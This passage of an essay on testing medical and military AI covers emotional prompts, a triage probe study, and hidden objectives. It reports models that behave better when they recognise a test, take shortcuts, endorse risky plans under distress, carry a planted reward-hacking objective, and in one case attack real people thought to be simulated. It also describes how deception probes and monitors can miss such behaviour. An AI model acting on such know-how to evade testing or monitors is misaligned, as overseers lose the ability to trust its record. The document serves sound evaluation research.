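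When a model gave a definite recommendation for both versions of a case, the two recommendations agreed in 78% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the comparison. Fear of treatment had its clearest effect on Claude, which declined to give a definite recommendation in 13 of the 67 cases, compared with four when the patient was neutral. Narayan and colleagues criticise this as excessive caution, but a frightened patient facing a close decision may be better served by a specialist than by a firm answer from a chatbot.

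Among the recommendations that changed after an expression of fear, 18 moved away from the hospital specialists' decision and ten moved towards it. Narayan and colleagues regard this as a clinical risk, but the evidence is thin. If changes were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The specialists' decision is also one team's view, and other experts might disagree with it.

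ChatGPT and Gemini recommended clips when a clinician described the case, but switched to coils when the patient described it in neutral language. Without the neutral version, a tester comparing the clinician's description with the frightened patient's message would have mistakenly attributed the change to fear.

Tone changed more than the recommendations did. When patients feared a rupture, 85% of Gemini's answers opened with sympathy and 4.5% led with the recommendation; when they feared treatment, the figures were 40% and 30%. The answers to patients who feared a rupture also contained the most confident wording in the study. Narayan and colleagues did not analyse tone for neutral patients, so their results show that the kind of fear affects tone, but not how much fear in general does. *DischargeSim* (2025), an earlier benchmark of conversations with patients leaving hospital, did compare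 anxious patients with neutral ones. Anxious patients received more supportive answers, while factual accuracy and completeness stayed fairly stable.

### Encouraging a premature decision

The largest effect on leading models comes from a study of decisions outside medicine. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, August 2026) reported 324 conversations in which a user planned, on weak evidence, to quit a job to write full time, expand an online shop with a loan, or emigrate. The user announced the decision and asked, "Good choice, right?" A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they encouraged the plan.

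Long conversations and emotional ones tend to go together, so the researchers separated them. When the user gave all the facts in one message, the average score was 12.2. Spreading the same facts over several messages raised it to 18.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding distress to those messages raised it to 31.5. The averages conceal wide differences between models (the changes in the table come from unrounded scores):

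| Model | Neutral | Distressed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

Only Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change. Neither price nor developer predicted which models would change, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has the same developer as Opus, became more encouraging.

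One of the score's eight items is a supportive tone, which can add up to 12.5 points, so some of the 12.9-point rise may reflect kinder wording rather than stronger endorsement. The judge was also one of the models being tested, but scores from a second judge, made by another company, rose by a similar 13.9 points. Human raters ranked the replies in roughly the same order but scored them about 24 points higher, so the difference between conditions is more trustworthy than the absolute scores. Truncated replies in the first round of data made GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look unaffected by distress. Shin and colleagues noticed the fault and collected those conversations again, but a tester who missed it would have passed both models.

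A patient who writes "I'm sure, I'm going to stop taking my tablets" is asking for the same kind of approval. A similar effect is reasonable to expect, though Shin and colleagues did not test this case.

### Why the results differ

These findings are consistent because they concern different outcomes. An exam question has a correct option that does not depend on how the user feels, so a capable model can usually ignore an emotional sentence placed before it. When a user asks for approval, the model is also responding to their distress, and training that rewards agreeable answers may favour reassurance. Tone is even easier to change, because a model can open sympathetically without altering any of the facts that follow. A hospital can therefore infer little from high exam accuracy about how emotional language will affect a model's endorsements or tone. Which outcome matters most depends on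 the product. A note-taking tool has to extract the facts, a triage tool has to send people to the right place, and a chatbot for patients has to resist approving a dangerous plan.

A strong argument for behavioural testing is that it doesn't require deciding whether the model has anything like anxiety. The tester sets the emotion in the messages, keeps the facts fixed and measures the harm. A hospital can also use the result to estimate risk. Suppose it receives 10,000 messages a month and counts 2,000 from distressed patients. If distress raises the error rate by five percentage points, the hospital should expect about 100 extra errors a month (2,000 × 0.05).

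### Conditions that the tester leaves out

A paired test shows only the effects of the factors the tester varies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* applied a careful version of this design to OpenAI's health product, using 60 versions of 30 clinical scenarios. It examined race, sex, barriers to care and anchoring (the pull of an early suggestion on a later judgement), but not the patient's emotion, so a hospital could not learn from it how the product treats a terrified patient.

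Small tests can also miss rare effects. If a model's answer changed in none of 40 cases, the true rate of change could still be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

The largest gap in the research is long conversations. Zhao and colleagues and Narayan and colleagues both used single messages, and both name this as a limitation. In *MedPRESS* (2026), models agreed with something unsafe in 5.9% of conversations at the patient's first message, 58.5% after the patient appealed to personal experience, and 75.7% by the fifth message. These patients applied pressure, which is not the same as expressing distress, but a test that stopped at the first message would have found the models mostly safe.

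The effect of emotion does not necessarily grow as a conversation goes on. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models interview simulated patients whose education, fluency, occupation and mood varied while the illness stayed the same. Mood had only a modest effect, which differed between models, whereas accuracy was seven or eight points higher with the most educated patients than with the least educated. Accuracy fell much more, by 13 to 39 points, when models had to interview the patient instead of receiving the full record at once.

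Testers can't cover every possible conversation, because a patient who may be calm or distressed at each of ten turns produces 1,024 emotional patterns for a single case, before testers vary the illness or the patient's education. Measuring a model's internal activations could help testers choose which conversations to examine, for example by identifying real ones that produce unusual activations. They could then write neutral and emotional versions of those conversations and measure whether the advice changes.

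## A triage model that registered emergencies it did not report

Activations could help a hospital more directly if they contained a warning that the model's answer left out. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) looked for such warnings in medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. A small language model missed more than half of the dangerous cases, yet a probe on its activations could tell most of them from harmless ones. The researchers then tried four ways of using this information to correct the model's answers. The inner state here is a pattern that represents danger to a patient, with no suggestion of an emotion or a goal.

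### The cases and the scoring

Basu, a physician, wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of these contained a hazard, such as an overdose, an obstetric emergency or a dangerous combination of drugs. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Only 12 of those contained a hazard. Three physicians labelled each case independently and settled disagreements by consensus, which gave 144 hazards and 256 benign cases.

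Both models were small. Qwen 2.5 7B is a general-purpose open model from Alibaba. Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can inspect and override. Each model was prompted to assess a message for a care coordinator and recommend an action. A program then searched the answer for phrases such as "call 911", "urgent care" or "contact your provider". If the answer contained none of them, the program counted it as finding no hazard.

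Qwen flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases. Steerling flagged 51 hazards and 78 benign cases. On the real messages alone, Qwen flagged three of the 12 hazards.

To build the probe, the researchers averaged Qwen's activations over all the tokens in each case. They trained the probe on four-fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest, rotating the split until they had tested it on every case. At the best of the 28 layers, the probe separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

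### The 53-point gap

Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's sensitivity from the probe's AUROC (0.982 − 0.451 = 0.531) and report a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points. But AUROC and sensitivity are different quantities. AUROC covers all possible thresholds, while sensitivity depends on a single one, and a model can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging everyone.

The published accuracy allows a fairer comparison. At its best layer, the probe classified 96.25% of the cases correctly, so it made 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%, which puts its sensitivity at least 44 points above Qwen's. Even if all 15 were false alarms, it wrongly flagged 6% of the benign cases, compared with Qwen's 16%.

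The keyword scoring matters more. Because Qwen was addressing a care coordinator, it often recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider", a phrase missing from the scoring list. With a refined list, Qwen's total rose from 65 hazards to 105 (73%), and the smallest possible gap fell to about 17 points. Some of the remaining misses may also come from the scoring. For example, 21 of the physician-written hazards concern privacy, and good advice about a privacy breach doesn't have to mention urgent care.

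The probe also had the advantage of learning from hundreds of labelled cases, while Qwen had only a short instruction. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a more even comparison. It asked a related model, Qwen3-8B, whether cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital, and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. Across 5,666 discharge records, those probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.858, and a probe on the model's activations reached 0.868. The output therefore contained nearly all the information the probe found, but with a cutoff of 50% the model predicted death for 36% of patients, when 16% died. Basu and colleagues did not score Qwen's output probabilities in this way, so a poorly chosen cutoff may explain some of the gap they found.

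### Hazards, authors and vocabulary

Basu wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A probe could therefore do well by recognising who wrote a case. Suppose it gave every physician-written case the same high score and every real message the same low one. Counting each tie between a hazard and a benign case as half gives:

AUROC = (132/144 × 188/256) + ½ × (132/144 × 68/256 + 12/144 × 188/256) ≈ 0.673 + 0.152 ≈ 0.83

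A probe could therefore score 0.83 on these cases without using any medical information. Basu and colleagues break down the models' answers by source but report the probe's results only for all 400 cases combined.

The reported totals still allow a partial check. A probe that recognised only the source of each case would have made 80 errors, and this one made 15. It must therefore have classified at least 185 of the 200 physician-written cases correctly, so it did distinguish hazards from benign cases among them. Its performance on the real messages is much less certain, because it could have missed all 12 of their hazards and still made only 15 errors. The AUROC narrows the range slightly, since it implies that the probe ranked about 680 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazard and a benign case in the wrong order. If all of those were pairs of real messages, the AUROC for real messages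 would be about 0.70. The probe's performance on the kind of message a hospital would receive could therefore be anything from mediocre to excellent.

The probe may also have relied on vocabulary. It already reached an AUROC of 0.96 at the earliest layer, where activations mostly reflect which words are present, and averaging them over the tokens makes the probe work much like a word count. A hospital can count words without access to a model's internals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats classifiers trained on the text. Those classifiers can be hard to beat. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone detected toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98.

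Basu and colleagues report no comparison between a probe and a word-based classifier. Probes sometimes do better in such comparisons. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a classifier based on word statistics did significantly worse than a probe, and the probe in Zhan and colleagues' study outperformed a word-based classifier by 0.025.

### Four attempts at repair

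The researchers first overrode the 20 concepts in Steerling most closely associated with each type of hazard. Oddly, switching those concepts off gave the best result. Overriding randomly chosen concepts had a similar effect, so the method was probably just disturbing the model.

The other three attempts used Qwen. In one, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and set the top 20 to their average level in the cases that Qwen had flagged correctly. In the other two, one at layer 22 and one at layer 23, they steered Qwen at the last token of the prompt along the direction from the average missed hazard to the average caught one.

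| Attempt | Missed hazards fixed | Caught hazards broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling, random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
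| Qwen, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written hazards.

The best result raised Qwen's total from 65 hazards to 80 and left 60 uncorrected. This may overstate the benefit, because the researchers calculated the steering direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it and don't report how many benign cases became false alarms. Steering that made Qwen more likely to recommend urgent care to everyone would also correct missed hazards. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. But at strength 5, the calculated direction gained ten cases and a random one lost six, so the calculated direction probably had some specific effect.

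The autoencoder result is harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but a faulty intervention would also have left the model's output unchanged. Testing the same set-up on a behaviour known to respond to steering would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, ran such a check on medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. The steering set-up worked, since it could alter the model's refusals, and it changed 38% to 56% of the medical answers in the conditions that Liu examined closely. But none of 29 versions reliably improved accuracy. Removing the pattern associated with these errors lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, perhaps because the model also uses that pattern to reason correctly.

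A probe may succeed where steering fails because the two are applied at different positions. Basu and colleagues' probe used the whole message, whereas their steering acted on the last token before the answer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) compared such positions in three models, using 60 triage cases. Probes on the patient's account identified emergencies with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00. Where the models chose a multiple-choice answer, the AUROCs fell to about 0.87, 0.84 and 0.53. The last is close to chance, so in that model emergencies were much easier to detect from the patient's account than at the point where it chose its answer.

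The same gap between reading a state and changing it appears outside medicine. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that the layer where a probe reads a concept best is not the one where steering works best, and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a state that probes could read well but interventions could not reliably change. More flexible methods might do better. Liu trained a small network to adjust the activations, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points, and Basu and colleagues suggest retraining the model itself.

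### The probe as an alarm

Basu and colleagues also suggest leaving the model's answers unchanged and using the probe as a separate monitor that refers cases to a person. They did not test this, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages and 600 contain a hazard, the same rate as in the real messages (12 in every 200). Assume the probe detects 90% of the hazards and wrongly flags 6% of the 9,400 benign messages. These are about the worst rates consistent with its 15 errors, provided it works equally well on real messages.

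The first row of the table shows Qwen's own results on the real messages, scaled up. It flagged three of 12 hazards and 18 of 188 benign cases. The last two rows show the results of applying a probe only to the 8,950 messages that Qwen did not flag.

| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Hazards missed | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's answers | 150 | 900 | 450 | 14% |
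| Probe on all messages | 540 | 564 | 60 | 49% |
| Probe on messages Qwen cleared | 405 | 510 | 45 | 44% |
| Weaker probe on messages Qwen cleared (50% sensitivity, 10% false alarms) | 225 | 850 | 225 | 21% |

The third row shows what the probe adds once Qwen's answer is known. A message that Qwen has cleared has a 5% chance of containing a hazard, and an alarm raises that to 44%. A nurse who would ignore a 5% risk might well act on a 44% risk. Even the weaker probe finds 225 hazards that would otherwise go unnoticed, with almost four false alarms for each. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that scores for triage systems should account for the unequal harms of missed emergencies and needless escalation. By that standard, the weaker alarm is worthwhile if missing a hazard does more harm than four unnecessary reviews, and if nurses keep reading the alarms carefully.

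The example assumes that the probe works as well on the hazards Qwen missed as on the others, an assumption that needs its own test. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in the early steps of arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the planted errors with AUROCs above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

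Performance may also drop on new data. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to recognise incorrect medical answers. The probes lost 0.03 AUROC on new specialties and about 0.10 on new writing styles, but 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of exam questions. In one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using its own messages, and at this base rate it would need to label nearly 1,700 of them to find 100 hazards.

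### Judging a reading by the decisions it improves

The failed repairs count against one use of internal evidence, which is correcting the model's answers. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader standard for interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The findings should lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, and those decisions should improve results. Passing a doubtful case to a nurse would count, even if the model's answer stayed wrong. By this standard, the triage alarm is a concrete proposal that nobody has validated.

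The standard is also demanding, because Orgad and colleagues want internal methods to beat ordinary alternatives such as better prompts or further training. Liu's results show why this comparison matters. Using a probe to withhold the least reliable 40% of answers raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points to 72.3%. But generating ten answers to each question and taking the most common one reached 72.7% without withholding any. The second method took ten times as much computation but needed no access to activations.

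Some researchers object to judging research by its usefulness, since nobody can predict which discoveries will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory research has value even without immediate uses. That value is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not help an official decide whether a particular reading belongs in a hospital's risk file.

People who favour looking inside models can point to a real but uncertain gain in the triage study, where the probe caught at least 24 more hazards than Qwen's answers did, even with the refined scoring. Those who favour behavioural testing can reply that ordinary testing had already exposed the problem. A hospital that knew a triage model missed more than a quarter of hazards would reject it without examining its activations.

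An alarm would matter more for a model good enough to pass its tests, if the activations still signaled the rare hazards it missed. Some evidence suggests that larger models retain such signals. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe for reasoning errors reached an AUROC of 0.977 in a model with 72 billion parameters, but only 0.669 in one with 7 billion. A hospital could test whether this helps in triage by running a probe, a word-based classifier and a second language model on the same real messages, then counting the hazards each finds in messages the first model cleared.

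## Hidden objectives and models that recognise tests

The triage model's flaw was easy to find because anyone who gave it enough dangerous cases could count the ones it missed. A hidden objective, meaning a goal-like representation that the developers did not intend, might never show up in such a count. A model that has one may pursue it only in situations the testers never tried, or only when nobody seems to be testing. This possibility is the strongest reason not to rely on behaviour alone, though its strength depends partly on what a clean test record can prove even under ideal conditions.

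### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system fails at an unknown rate p, and that testers run n tests, each independent of the others and representative of real use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, because if the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such test campaigns would have produced at least one failure.

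After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean up to 100 failures a month at a hospital that handles 10,000 messages a month. After 300,000 clean tests, the rate could be as high as 0.001%, which would mean at most about one failure every ten months at the same hospital.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, explained what this means for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The software that keeps an airliner flying should fail less than about once in a billion hours. Under the bound above, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or more than 300 years on a thousand machines running in parallel.

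Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote on each action. If the versions fail independently, most of them will very rarely fail together. But showing that they fail independently, to the necessary precision, would take as much testing as measuring the whole system's reliability directly. The same problem arises when a hospital uses a second language model to check the first. Two models trained on similar text may miss the same things, and multiplying their error rates would then greatly underestimate how often both fail.

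Language models are quick to test, so the number of tests needed is less of an obstacle than it was for aircraft. Making the tests representative is the harder problem.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests, more tests of the same kind will not show how it behaves outside them. Similarly, a driver who slows down only for speed cameras will have a perfect record at the cameras, however fast they drive elsewhere.

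Recent models very often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a wider weakening of the properties that make models easy to oversee. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute expected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

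A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found significant evaluation awareness in the earlier Mythos 5 and noted that the model did not always verbalise this awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately examines how readily models distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do so.

Internal evidence can reveal a model's unwritten suspicions that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such evidence with Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts,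 compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 96% and 43% figures measure different things. Wondering about a test is much weaker than letting the thought shape a choice. Still, they allow a rough calculation of how much a clean record would lose if a cautious tester threw out every test that the model might have recognised:

| Tests thrown out | Bound after 300 clean tests | Bound after 300,000 clean tests |
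|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.0010% |
| 43% | 1.7% | 0.0018% |
| 96% | 22% | 0.025% |
| All | No bound | No bound |

Discarding 43% of the tests matters little, and even losing 96% is tolerable if the tester began with 300,000. But this assumes that the remaining tests represent real use. The model may have missed them because they were too simple to look like tests, and they would then reveal little about the complicated situations where a hidden objective would matter.

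Throwing tests out may also be too cautious, because a model can recognise a test and behave as it always does. Let s_T be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, and s_U the share of real tasks in which it does. Let f₁ be its failure rate when it suspects a test and f₀ its failure rate when it doesn't. If nothing else separates tests from real use, then

failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (s_T − s_U) × (f₀ − f₁)

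The test record misleads only if the model sometimes recognises tests and behaves differently when it does. Cheema complains that Anthropic has put effort into measuring how often the model recognises tests but has published little or nothing about how much, or in which direction, this changes its behaviour.

A small experiment suggests how much recognising a test could change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

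If a model with Fable 5.2's two rates suspected a test in 96% of tests and 10% of real tasks, it would take shortcuts in about 8% of tests and 31% of real tasks. With Fable 5.1's rates, the gap would be only about three percentage points, so Fable 5.1's test score would be worse but more trustworthy. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and the comparison used only one artificial task. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some of the unlabelled runs, which would make the true effect larger. However, the experiment needed no access to activations, so a hospital could repeat it by adding one line to its own test prompts.

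Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest in the models that most often misjudged what a test was for. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose changed its performance substantially, and naming a wrong purpose had the opposite effect. So a model's belief about what a test measures may matter more than whether it recognises the test. OpenAI could find this gap because it sees how its models behave in use, but a hospital choosing a new model has no such record yet.

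The opposite mistake, taking reality for a test, has already caused trouble. During a UK AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that these people were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. This matters to armies because their exercises are designed to resemble operations.

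### The blind auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, a group led from Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective. They built a model with such an objective and asked researchers who did not know what it was to investigate the model.

The aim was to exploit errors in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents describing a long list of supposed errors, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others on the list, although its training had never rewarded it for doing so. This is good evidence of a goal-like representation, because a model that had only learned separate habits would not have extended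 them to new cases.

Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to expose the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it.

Seth and Sankarapu cite this as a success for interpretability tools, but the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. The game therefore can't show how much the other teams gained from looking inside the model and how much from reading its training data. The training data may have helped a lot, since it contained documents that described the relevant errors outright. The result is also weak evidence about what prompts alone can achieve, because it comes from one unsuccessful team and one model. It is still a concern for hospitals that buy commercial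 models, because they usually have the same access as the fourth team.

A planted objective is useful because the researchers know the answer, so they can confirm that a method finds something real and compare methods on the same problem. They can't learn from it how often objectives like this arise by accident. A natural objective might leave no documents behind, and it might be vaguer or spread over many patterns that each look harmless. The game also included no model without a hidden objective, so an auditor who always reported one would have been right, and the game can't be used to measure the false alarm rate.

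The 3/n bound applies to auditing methods too. If a method finds the planted objective in each of k independently built models, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/k. Researchers would need about 60 such models to show that a method misses fewer than 5% of planted objectives. A single model leaves the bound at 95%, however many teams succeed on it. Even a result from 60 models would apply to natural objectives only if those resembled the planted ones.

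### Showing that something is absent

These difficulties explain why Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for some claims and reject it for others. One successful attempt shows that a model has a capability. Testers can measure bias, which is a difference in rates between groups, on a sample from a known population. But the claim that a model has no hidden objective covers every situation it might meet, including those in which it would behave differently because nobody was testing it.

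One review of 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents calls an assurance "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim can be true, but the review warns that regulators treat it as better supported than it is. It compares the level of model access implied by the evidence each document accepts with the access outside evaluators actually get. None of the seven main cases matched on every claim. The EU's AI Act, for instance, expects human overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output but sets no standard for checking whether they do.

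Seth and Sankarapu's point about identical test records is only as strong as the model's concealment. Let c be the chance that a flawed model passes every test, and assume that a sound model always does. If 1% of models are flawed to begin with, then

P(flawed | clean record) = 0.01c / (0.01c + 0.99)

A model that hides its objective perfectly has c = 1, so the chance of a flaw stays at 1% after any number of tests. If a flawed model instead reveals its flaw once in every 1,000 tests on average, it has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, and a clean record reduces the chance of a flaw to 0.05%. If an army should field a weapon only when the chance of a flaw is below 0.2%, its decision depends on which kind of model it has, and it can't determine that from the test record alone. Seth and Sankarapu's argument holds exactly when concealment is perfect and weakens quickly as concealment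 becomes less reliable.

They want legal texts to limit the weight of behavioural evidence. They also want developers who already give evaluators voluntary access before release to add three kinds of internal evidence: probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run into another to see which ones change the output. They do not ask for an immediate legal mandate, and they say interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap by itself.

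Deception probes are the most developed of these tools. In one set of results that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes distinguished honest answers from strategically deceptive ones with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, and detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. The scenarios were realistic, but a different system prompt or type of deception could lower these rates.

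Even at those rates, a probe can't certify that a model is honest. Suppose a model writes 10,000 replies a month, and the probe catches 95% of deceptive replies but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If the model never deceives anyone, the probe will raise about 100 alarms. If the model deceives once in 1,000 replies, the probe will raise about 109 (9,990 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.95). Chance alone would move the monthly total up or down by about ten, so the number of alarms would not show whether the model was deceptive. Somebody would have to read the flagged replies to find the deceptive ones. The probe would still be useful, because a reviewer could manage 109 replies but not 10,000.

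Seth and Sankarapu also point to a "refusal cliff" in models that reason at length. Probes show that the internal signal for refusing a harmful request can be strong during the reasoning and then drop sharply before the answer. They describe this state as invisible from outside. The drop itself is, but an ordinary test would count the harmful answer that follows. The probe shows where the refusal was lost, which helps a developer fix the model more than it helps an official estimate how often it fails.

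### How far to trust the tools

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* predicts that evidence from a model's internals alone will rarely lead a company to do anything expensive, such as withdrawing the model. If a deception probe fires suspiciously but nobody can point to a harmful action, the people in charge will probably doubt the probe, even if it is accurate. The essay still considers internal methods useful for finding an input on which the model does something plainly wrong, and for supporting one interpretation of bad behaviour over another, such as sabotage over accident. It also warns that searching hard enough for such inputs might make any model look bad.

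This prediction about people doesn't settle whether they would be right to ignore the probe. An institution can partly guard against the problem by deciding in advance how it will respond to a reading. Redwood Research suggests commitments, possibly legally binding ones, that take effect when a reading crosses a set threshold. An army's contract could require that a flagged model go back for further tests, so that nobody has to persuade others to test it after the money has been spent. The essay also acknowledges that a reading could convince people if it had proved good at predicting behaviour.

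A more technical objection is that explanations can change when a prompt is reworded. Researchers often study a model using a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, that imitates part of it in a form people can interpret. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested such imitations for five families of small open models. They reworded sentences while trying to keep the meaning and compared the 20 most active features before and after. Replacing one word with a synonym left roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 in place on average, depending on the model and the type of imitation. Rephrasing the whole sentence left about 5 to 14. In one example, the leading features changed from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have approved a worrying request.

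Those results come from attacks, so ordinary rewording might do less damage, and a more thorough attacker could do more. The formal part of the work asks how far the imitation can stray from the model it stands in for. For a set of inputs, Ladner and Althoff look for the smallest number δ such that

|h − ĥ| ≤ δ for every input in the set,

where h is any one of the model's activations and ĥ is the imitation's version of it. They proved upper limits on δ and found that the imitations became less faithful in later layers. Retraining the imitation of one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, lowered the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive rewording.

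Some of this instability comes from the model itself. Changing one word also changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time, and a faithful explanation should change when the computation does. The models tested were also far smaller than those a hospital or army would buy, and the experiments did not cover probes. An official can still apply the finding by checking, before a reading goes into the risk file, whether it stays the same when the input is reworded.

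Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey explained in December 2026 that the team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, and the team examines activations after incidents to work out why a model acted as it did. Barez and colleagues find it unclear whether current interpretability methods are suited to the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

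A tool that falls short of that standard can still be worth using, just as a smoke alarm is useful without being a primary defence against fire. But under that standard, a clean reading does not justify dropping other precautions.

### Why goals need different evidence from emotions

An affect-like representation responds to the model's situation, so testers can look for its effects by recreating that situation. They have done this with situations involving frightened patients and with programming tasks that had no honest solution. If the model recognises the test, that could change the results here too, but there is no particular reason to expect the representation to stop affecting behaviour whenever someone is testing.

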